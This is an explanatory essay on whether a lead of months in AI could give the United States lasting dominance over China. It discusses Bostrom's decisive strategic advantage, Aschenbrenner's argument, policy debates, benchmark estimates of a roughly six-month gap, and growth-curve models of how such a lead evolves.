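# Whether a lead of months in AI would give one state lasting dominance over a rival

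## What does it mean to say that a lead in AI could be decisive?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and the usual estimate is that the best American systems are about six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Some strategists believe that a lead of this size could let the United States dominate China, and perhaps everyone else, permanently. They expect AI to take over the research that improves AI. Progress would then speed up so much that a few months might separate AI as capable as a good human expert from AI far more capable than any human. For a while, no rival could match the weapons or industry of the state that got there first. Critics reply that followers usually catch up, that armies and economies take years to absorb a new technology, and that a country with nuclear weapons is hard to coerce, however capable its opponent's AI is.

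The argument comes from a 2014 philosophy book and reached a much larger audience through a 2024 essay series. In November 2024, Congress received a similar argument as a formal recommendation.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

A lead is the time the follower needs to reach the capability that the leader has now. A capability gap is the difference between what the two sides' systems can do at the same moment. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) illustrates the distinction with one cyclist trailing another up a steep hill. The distance between them grows once the front rider passes the top and speeds down the far side. For example, a rider who stays ten seconds behind is 20 metres back when both climb at two metres a second, and 150 metres back when both descend at fifteen. Similarly, a six-month lead in AI may separate two office assistants that most customers could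 not tell apart or, in a period of very fast progress, a system that can design a new weapon from one that cannot understand the design.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is neither, because it does only one thing. A system that could do the work of a competent lawyer, programmer or logistics officer would be AGI. A state that owned it would, in effect, have many more of the skilled workers it already employs. Claims about lasting dominance mostly concern superintelligence.

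An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that results when AI does the research that improves AI. It might end in superintelligence, or it could stall early. Engineers could also reach superintelligence without an explosion, for example after forty years of ordinary research.

The key term is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which means that a project has technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This requires much more than superiority. Mateusz, in an analysis written at the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where a far stronger state failed to install or keep the government it wanted. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. The comparison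 is loose, as he half admits, because no industrial state has had much to gain from trying harder. But it does show that a state with far better technology may not get its way with the effort and losses it is willing to accept.

### Bostrom's front-runner

Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead that it could dictate the future. He compared the length of the takeoff, the passage from human-level to strongly superhuman AI, with the usual lag between rival projects. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before the next one starts. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and there may not be one that gains an overwhelming lead.

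Bostrom used Cold War technologies to estimate how far a runner-up usually lags behind the leader. The lag was about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for a satellite launch, 1 for a human in space, 4 for an intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. So lags of a few months to a few years are normal, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom thought that in a takeoff of middling speed, the leader might or might not finish before a rival started.

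He then argued that even a middling takeoff might leave one winner, because it need not run at an even pace. He wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the design effort spent on improving it, which he calls optimisation power, and R is its recalcitrance, meaning how hard it is to improve. The effort comes from the project's staff, the rest of the world, and the system itself. At first the system contributes almost nothing. The "crossover" comes when it contributes more than the staff and the rest of the world combined. From then on, each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next, and if recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential.

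Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months from the human baseline to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months before its nearest rival. The leader reaches the crossover in month 9 and superintelligence in month 12. The follower starts in month 6 and reaches the crossover in month 15. Between months 12 and 15, the leader has a superintelligence while the follower's system still depends mostly on human engineers. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and could make it permanent by disabling the competing projects.

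The lead in this example stays at six months, because the follower, left alone, would reach superintelligence in month 18, six months after the leader. Only the capability gap grows. The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader along the way, and that three to six months are enough to turn a superior machine into control over a rival. Bostrom discusses the first assumption with some care. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through imitation, publication, trade or theft, works against any front-runner, though he thinks a follower who falls too far behind may no longer be able to use what it copies, and a leader may stop its leaks or sabotage the others. The example itself gives much less support for the second assumption.

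Early readers saw that whether a lead could be decisive depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. In *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on the chapter, KatjaGrace (2014) observed that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher in the group, agreed that very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it was unexpected. Otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and he thought a government was more likely to seize a dominant AI firm's assets than the firm was to seize the world's. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) disputes a broader form of the objection, which holds that sudden jumps in technology are rare, that progress will spread over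 many projects as it did in the Industrial Revolution, and that the others will form coalitions against whoever is ahead.

### A lead of "mere months"

Bostrom's chapter left open whether a state, a firm or even a lone programmer would run the winning project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He draws on the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with technology some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won a ground war in 100 hours, although Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could give as large an advantage as the coalition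 had over Iraq.

The arithmetic holds only for the upper part of that range. At ten times the old pace, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. A lead of six months equals only about five years, a far smaller advantage in equipment than the one in the Gulf War. For six months to equal 20 to 30 years, military technology would have to advance at 40 to 60 times the old pace.

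"If there is a rapid intelligence explosion", Aschenbrenner writes, it is "plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months might then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The first superintelligences might then give a decisive advantage before anyone had deployed them widely, for instance by hacking the other side's forces to a standstill. He also holds that the advantage would be enough to disarm a nuclear power. His claim about a lead of years rests on fast military research and on factories, so a reader can accept it without accepting the claim about months, which requires an explosion fast enough that a handful of new systems could do what would otherwise take an arsenal.

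### How the race reached Washington

American talk of an AI race with China is older than either claim. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon found the rivalry useful. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping limits on the sale of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Transformer is openly hostile to the race story, so its chronology is safer to rely on than its account of motives. It also reports that after ChatGPT's release in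 late 2022, some senior officials came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first.

For most of this period, "winning the race" could mean just ordinary economic competition. Mateusz dates the change to 2024 and credits mainly two texts, Aschenbrenner's and an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain clear military superiority through AI and offer other countries a share of the benefits.

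The idea appeared in an official document in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made its top recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission advises Congress and cannot bind it, but all twelve members voted for the report. It called for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence-procurement rating that would give the project national priority for supplies. Its definition of AGI combines the usual standard, systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, with one close to superintelligence, systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A programme could meet the lower standard without delivering any of the dominance that people expect from the higher one. Mateusz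 also reports the journalist Garrison Lovely's complaint that the commission cited no evidence of a Chinese government plan to win decisive advantage through AGI. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners about the proposal the following February, described a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China.

Politicians went on talking about an AI race without always relying on the theory behind it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction, and David Sacks, then the administration's lead official on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", which makes the race a contest for customers. In June 2026, *US officials fear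 ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks were worried that China was eroding the American lead. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) described a congressional hearing the same month that showed support in both parties for keeping that lead. By November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) was warning in a joint report that American businesses already make wide use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It compared the danger to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment through rural telephone networks. Such dependence could do real harm regardless of who reaches superintelligence first. So a politician who talks of winning the AI race may hold Bostrom's view, or may only want American firms to sell more.

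### Four links

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the belief in a decisive lead the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, automated research makes the lead insurmountable. The leader then turns its lead into new weapons and industrial capacity, and uses these to neutralise its opponents and hold on to its position. With small changes, these steps form a chain of four links.

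1. The lead persists or widens while both sides accelerate.
2. The leader turns better AI into usable power, such as weapons, cyber operations or production.
3. That power overcomes the rival's deterrent and whatever countermeasures the rival takes.
4. The leader can keep its position afterwards.

If any one of these fails, the claim fails. Theft could erase the lead, and Aschenbrenner himself thought that American laboratories were so poorly guarded that China could simply take the key algorithms or the finished model. A state might keep its lead but have only designs to show for it, because factories and trained crews take time. It might build the weapons but not dare use them against a country able to retaliate. Or it might win a commanding position, then lose it or decline to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and, as Bostrom notes, may have been in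 a position to gain a decisive military advantage, but its monopoly ended without it having achieved world domination.

All four links are factual claims, separate from the questions of whether American dominance would be good and whether racing is the best way to get it. Mateusz observes that people usually argue about whether to race, and assume that AI could deliver such dominance and that American dominance would be good.

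The probability of a chain is the product of the probabilities of its links, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have held. People who find each link fairly likely tend to be too sure of the whole chain. If four independent links each have a probability of 70%, the chain has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. For the chain to reach even odds, each link would have to be about 84% likely.

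But the links are probably not independent. A very steep intelligence explosion would widen the capability gap, speed up weapons design and leave the rival less time to respond. Suppose a steep explosion, in which each link has a 95% chance of holding, is as likely as slow progress, in which each has a 45% chance. Each link still averages 70%, but the chance that the whole chain holds is now about 43%. If the links always held or failed together, it would be the full 70%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Success at one link can also make another less likely, since a visibly widening lead gives the rival a stronger reason to sabotage it or to harden its own defences. A state might also achieve dominance without a military showdown, through a self-reinforcing economic lead, which the research institute RAND calls a decisive economic advantage.

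### No finishing line

The main opposing view treats AI as an important general-purpose technology, like electricity, which improves continuously, spreads to everyone and rewards the countries that use it best. Chinese planners describe AI this way. According to Transformer, the country's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues describe a similar view among Western experts, who expect AI to replace a great deal of human work but not to produce any military technology that lets one state prevail over all the others.

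"There is no race with a clear end point", writes Dan Wang, who covers Chinese technology and industry, in his annual letter for 2025, quoted by Sam Roggeveen in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* Wang accepts that American models are better and puts China behind, "but not by years". If an American laboratory reaches superintelligence, he expects Chinese ones to follow closely, much as other states followed with the bomb. He thinks success depends on whether a country can generate enough electricity, rebuild its manufacturing and get its companies and workers to use the technology, and that China might do better on those measures once computing power stops being the main bottleneck. Roggeveen notes that coming first with the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that it is much less clear that coming second or third made a great difference in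 the Cold War. He thinks whether AI is a race depends partly on which of those two situations the United States and China are in.

Bostrom's argument can still hold if progress is continuous, though. In his six-month example, both projects climb the same smooth curve, and the gap between them widens because the curve gets steeper. The lack of a finish line weakens his argument only if the curve also stays shallow enough for a follower six months behind to remain dangerous. Wang allows for the possibility of a lasting lead, since he doubts an American monopoly "unless" the advantage "is decisive immediately". How quickly the leader would have to act depends on how far behind the follower is.

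## How far apart are the United States and China, and what does a gap in months measure?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Evaluators reach these figures by testing released models. A six-month lag means the best Chinese model now does about as well on the tests as the best American model did six months ago.

### Working out a lag

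The gap in months is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score. Measuring it requires a score that covers many skills and keeps its meaning from one year to the next. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

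The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6, just above GPT-5. The first American model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. So Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

A second method divides the gap in points by the speed of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. Six months of progress is therefore about 7 points. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best American model was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, a gap of 6.1 points, or just over five months. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and widened the gap to 7.8 points, or more than six and a half months.

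The two methods give different answers because the frontier, the best score any model has reached, moves in jumps. Every score from just above GPT-5's up to 153.5 gets the same date, November 2025, so looking up the date tends to understate how far behind the follower is.

The margins of error are also wide. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a range of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed the bottom of that range more than eight months earlier, and no American model had yet reached the top. The comparison is probably more reliable than this suggests, because the ranges for recent models all stretch much further up than down. That looks like uncertainty about the whole scale, which would shift both countries' scores together.

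The size of the capability gap also depends on how fast models improve. Models without the new kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would be a gap of 3 points instead of 7.

### The estimates

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The data run to December 2025. For the months since January 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier edition of this comparison gave three months and 7 points. At the usual rate of progress, 8 points would take nearly seven months rather than four, and much of that discrepancy is probably because the frontier advances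 in jumps.

The four-month figure covers open-weight models from any country, but the strongest of these in early 2026 were Chinese. Leaving out China's closed models seems to have made little difference, since Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, released in preview on the same day as Kimi K2.6, scored slightly lower.

Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar result. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that the institute judged two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to perform like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months.

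According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier but cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, found a smaller lag for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of which models solved which tasks. By this measure, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so it was about six months behind. On cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of a little over four months.

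CAISI and the British institute then jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 in offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models, and that it failed at the hardest levels of a test in writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws.

Stanford's annual AI Index shows a closer race for 2026. *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads*, a news brief from the technology company Tech Jacks Solutions, reports that the index found American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of performance rankings several times. This finding and Epoch's unbroken American lead can both be true only if they come from different tests. The brief also puts a Chinese model, Qwen3.5-Omni, within three points of the best American models on the ECI. That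 is hard to reconcile with Epoch's own table, where Alibaba's later Qwen 3.6 Max is more than seven points below GPT-5.4 Pro.

In the autumn, observers gave rougher estimates. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a Harvard audience on 5 October that the American lead was "somewhere in the order of six months or so" (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). At the same event, Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness, called the race increasingly "neck and neck". Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* on 12 November.

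At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch comparison that put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article also projected that the gap might grow to nine months because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and to distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

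The many estimates near six months are not independent, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. Sullivan and Wang gave judgements that probably rest on the same public evaluations. Six months is a reasonable estimate for released models, give or take two or three months.

### Why the estimates disagree

Companies can raise a model's scores on well-known tests by tuning it to them, or by training it on data that happens to contain the answers. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI put it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding test, they scored 75% and 81%. Tuning may explain part of why the gap is wider on PortBench, though PortBench is also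 harder, which leaves more room for the better model to score higher. On easy tests the gap nearly disappears. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of mathematics problems for secondary-school competitions, against 100% for GPT-5.5. The evaluators had used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and without it GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower.

Percentages cause even more confusion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford's 2025 index, in which the American lead in performance shrinks from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Yet *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence described a 6% gap in June 2026 as a record low, after an average of 10 to 15% over the preceding year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, announced a new record low of around 3%. Seven weeks later, the best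 Chinese model scored 47 on the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, 28% below the best American model's 65.

Each of these numbers depends on the choice of tests and on where the scale starts, so the differences between them do not show one gap shrinking and growing. A difference of 7 points on the ECI is about 4% of a score of 160. If Epoch had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, that score would be 60, and the same difference would be almost 12% of it. A lag in months is easier to interpret because it does not depend on the zero point.

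The size of the gap depends on which dates are compared, because a model usually exists before the public can use it. Epoch's table gives two dates for OpenAI's o3, its announcement in December 2024 and its release in April 2025. o3 was the first American model to score higher than DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025. DeepSeek was seven and a half months behind counting from o3's release and more than eleven counting from its announcement, although the version OpenAI first announced may have been weaker than the one it released.

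Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but they seem to hold them back for less time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out, and adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. The two months is the author's own estimate, but an adjustment in that direction is plausible. It matters for the argument about dominance because, if AI speeds up AI research, laboratories will use their internal models for that work rather than the released ones.

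### Kimi K3's summer

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. Moonshot published its results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on 12 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Within hours, K3 became the first Chinese model to top a popular coding leaderboard. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind those two American models.

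Chow wrote in the South China Morning Post that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" (*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, 2026). The evidence was only a few days old, and the newspaper belongs to Alibaba, which had just presented a new model of its own. By mid-September Kimi K3 ranked ninth. The Associated Press reported in *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) that new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had overtaken it.

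Kimi K3 lost six places in two months, which can happen without a model getting any worse, because a ranking counts how many models are ahead. A Chinese model can drop four places or more because four American companies have models that are only slightly better. A lag measured in months is steadier, but it also depends on when models are released. It grows by one month for every month in which the follower releases nothing better, then drops when it does.

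Chinese companies released several strong models in 2026: a preview of DeepSeek V4 in April, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in July, and GLM-5.3 in August. The measured gap was smaller just after each release than just before it. Bloomberg's record low for the gap was in June, the month GLM-5.2 came out. By late November, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, but it was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware points out that part of that difference came from a change in the tests, because the Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones.

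### Looking backwards

All these measurements show how long ago American models could first do what Chinese models can do now. The argument about a decisive lead depends on how long China will take to reach what American laboratories have today, which nobody can observe until it happens. The two numbers are equal only if the lag stays constant, and Epoch's range of four to 14 months since 2023 suggests that it does not.

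The measured lag also reflects whatever help the follower gets from the leader. Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy techniques that have already worked, and buy training material more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the American advantage in computing power alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation closes about half of that gap. The evidence for that share is thin, since it comes largely from a few experiments published by DeepSeek. But if it is roughly right, China could be six months behind as long as it can learn from American companies, and more than a year behind if it had to work alone.

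### Chips, power, adoption and robots

The United States is clearly ahead in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, but estimates of its lead vary greatly. Wang puts total American capacity at about seven times China's. The Institute for Progress compares only the leading laboratories and finds that the American ones have about 16 times as much compute, even after counting the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Sullivan says that China makes about 4% as many chips as the American company Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40%.

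That last figure looks too high. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, which also uses the institute's data, chips rented remotely provide nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. More than half therefore comes from other sources, so renting and smuggling have not quite doubled the supply, whereas Sullivan's numbers imply a tenfold increase. Chips that Chinese companies bought legally might explain some of the difference.

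China leads in electricity. According to Wang's figures in Freedom Frequency, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added roughly 200. China has 39 nuclear power plants under construction and the United States has none. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that this helps China's models much. Industry uses almost two-thirds of the country's electricity, and although cheap power makes it easier to run inefficient chips, it cannot replace the advanced ones that China lacks. She is similarly sceptical that talent gives China much of an advantage, since of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

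Many observers think China is better than the United States at putting AI to use, and Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister and China specialist, has said it is many steps ahead. An article in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika summarised in Russian, argues the opposite. American firms use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. When Chinese hospitals and government offices announced in 2025 that they were adopting DeepSeek, many installed it on stand-alone machines that were not connected to their other systems. Some small hospitals still kept patient records on paper. These facts favour the United States in office work, at least for now. China may have an advantage in public support. In a Stanford survey that Wang cites, 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic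 about AI, more than double the American share.

China has the advantage in factories. It installs more industrial robots each year than any other country, and its government has made AI in manufacturing an explicit priority. Some Chinese researchers believe that combining AI with robots is a better route to general intelligence than improving models alone. Wang does not know whether they are right, but he thinks the strategy might work.

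China therefore leads in electricity and robots, the United States leads in models and compute, and which country leads in adoption is disputed. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, because it would have almost every other advantage if it solved its compute shortage. He is now more doubtful. The compute gap is still widening, and he expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

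## When both sides accelerate, does a six-month lead grow or shrink?

If China stays exactly six months behind while both countries speed up, the capability gap grows even though the lead in time does not, as in Bostrom's example. The lead shrinks if American AI also speeds up Chinese research, and it grows if the United States can put many more AI researchers to work than China can.

### Six months on three curves

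Suppose AI in both countries follows the same growth curve, with the follower L months behind. The gap at any moment is the leader's capability divided by the follower's.

In the simplest case, both sides' capability doubles every d months, and a leader who is L months ahead is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. With a six-month lead and a doubling every four months, the ratio is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If capability doubles every month, the ratio is 2^6, or 64. The ratio stays the same as long as the pace does, so after ten years the two countries would be no further apart in relative terms.

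A doubling every four months is close to the present pace if progress is measured in compute. Figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) imply that doubling the compute behind a model adds about 4.5 points to its ECI score. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains about that much every four months. Some of that gain comes from chips and some from better algorithms.

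Growth accelerates if each gain in capability raises the percentage rate at which the next gains arrive. A common way to write this is

dA/dt = kA^(1+e)

where A is capability, k is a constant and e is greater than zero. (If e is zero, the equation gives steady doubling again.) The solution is a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date, the blow-up point. Hardly anyone expects AI to become infinitely capable, but the curve may fit reality well until something stops it. If the leader is s months from the blow-up point, the follower is s + L months from it, and the leader is ((s + L)/s)^(1/e) times as capable. With e = 0.5 and a lead of six months, the gap grows like this:

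| Leader's time to blow-up | Follower's time to blow-up | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 18 months | 2.25 times |
| 6 months | 12 months | 4 times |
| 3 months | 9 months | 9 times |
| 1 month | 7 months | 49 times |

With twelve months to go, the leader's systems will double in the next three and a half months. The gap is still smaller than under steady doubling every four months, because it reflects growth over the past six months, when progress was slower. Eleven months later, the leader's systems double in nine days. A government that measured the gap early on would get little warning of how large it would become.

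The blow-up in the last row of the table may never happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that an AI has to design and train its successor before the successor can help with anything. He calls the time this takes the generation time, and proves that there can be no blow-up unless it falls towards zero fast enough. Some improvements take seconds, such as changing the software around a model. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print advanced chips takes decades. Ord therefore expects the generation time to hit a floor. Suppose the floor is one month, and each generation is twice as capable as the one before. Growth would then stop accelerating and settle into steady doubling, at most once a month. The leader could complete at most six generations in six months, so the gap could never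 exceed 64 times.

The gap can also widen rapidly without capability ever becoming infinite. In one such example from Ord, capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If this pattern continued, then by Ord's formula a leader with a six-month lead would be six times as capable as its rival after half a year, and more than 200 times as capable after a year.

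Progress might also hit a ceiling, perhaps because of the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or a lack of training data for certain skills. Capability would then follow an S-shaped curve, which looks like steady doubling at first and flattens out near the top. The table shows a six-month lead on an S-curve that begins by doubling every month. The table starts when the leader is halfway to the ceiling.

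| Month | Leader, share of ceiling | Follower, share of ceiling | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.5% | 32 times |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 8 times |
| 6 | 98% | 50% | 2 times |
| 9 | 99.8% | 89% | 1.1 times |

When both sides are far below the ceiling, the leader is 64 times as capable as the follower. Nine months after the leader gets halfway to the ceiling, its advantage has almost gone. The best time to use the lead may be around three months after the halfway point, when the ratio is already falling but the leader's systems are nearly as good as they will ever be and the follower's are still far worse.

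Ord raises the possibility that intelligence explosions end at different levels. If the level depends on how many chips a country can run, the country with more chips would level off higher, and part of the gap between the two countries would last as long as its advantage in chips.

On all three curves, the leader can use each new AI capability, such as finding flaws in military software, six months before the follower can. The steeper the curve, the more the leader's systems improve in those six months. A 64-fold gap that lasts a week may be useless to an army that needs months to build anything, and a threefold gap could last for years but still be too small to overpower anyone.

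### What "64 times as capable" would mean

Intelligence has no natural unit, so these ratios depend on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks steady in Elo points (the usual chess rating) but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, a gap of 7 ECI points between two models, or six months of progress, is about 4% of the score, a factor of about three in compute, and a factor of about 1,100 in capability if capability is defined as the exponential of the score, as Cunningham and colleagues define it.

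The ratio is easiest to interpret when A stands for efficiency. The amount of work a country's AI can do is then its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its systems, so a 64-fold gap means the leader can run 64 times as many AI workers on the same chips. Ord calls this a labour explosion, because it adds workers without making any of them cleverer. Having 64 times as many competent programmers would be a huge advantage in finding and repairing software flaws, but it might help much less with a problem that none of them can solve.

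The gap may also be much wider in some fields than in others. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to speed up further progress in "narrow" capabilities than in all capabilities at once. Narrow capabilities involve tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics. Improving AI algorithms is partly such a task, so the feedback could be strong there without making AI much better at running a factory or planning a military campaign. The leader would then be far ahead in cyber operations, and perhaps in some areas of weapons design, but not in everything that a war requires.

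### Whose AI speeds up whose research?

The two countries follow the same curve only if each one's pace depends on its own AI. Suppose the leader builds a system that makes AI research ten times as fast, which Ord notes would bring a decade of human-speed progress every year. If the follower has to build such a system itself, it gets there six months later, and by then the leader has made five years of human-speed progress. At today's rate, five years is worth 70 points on the ECI, compared with 7 for six months. From then on both move at the same speed, and the leader is still six months ahead.

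Now suppose both countries get the speed-up on the same day, because the leader sells access to its system or the follower steals a copy. The follower was six months of ordinary research behind, and it can now do that research in 18 days. Its lag falls to 18 days, and the capability gap is no larger than before.

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument depends on this distinction, though he did not see it at first. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI progress would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that at several points in the last 300 years, one great power could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress is ten times as fast, a three-year lead should give as much advantage as a 30-year lead used to, and if it is 100 times as fast, about four months should be enough.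 At ten times normal speed, a six-month lead equals only five years, as in the Gulf War comparison.

The argument that a lead of months would give lasting dominance requires the leader to keep its lead while both sides speed up. Kokotajlo thought it could do this by keeping its discoveries secret, since spies and leaks would not become ten times as effective just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Paul Christiano replied that a project that hoards its discoveries gives up most of what it could get by trading them, including equipment and other people's private discoveries, and would fall behind the projects that trade.

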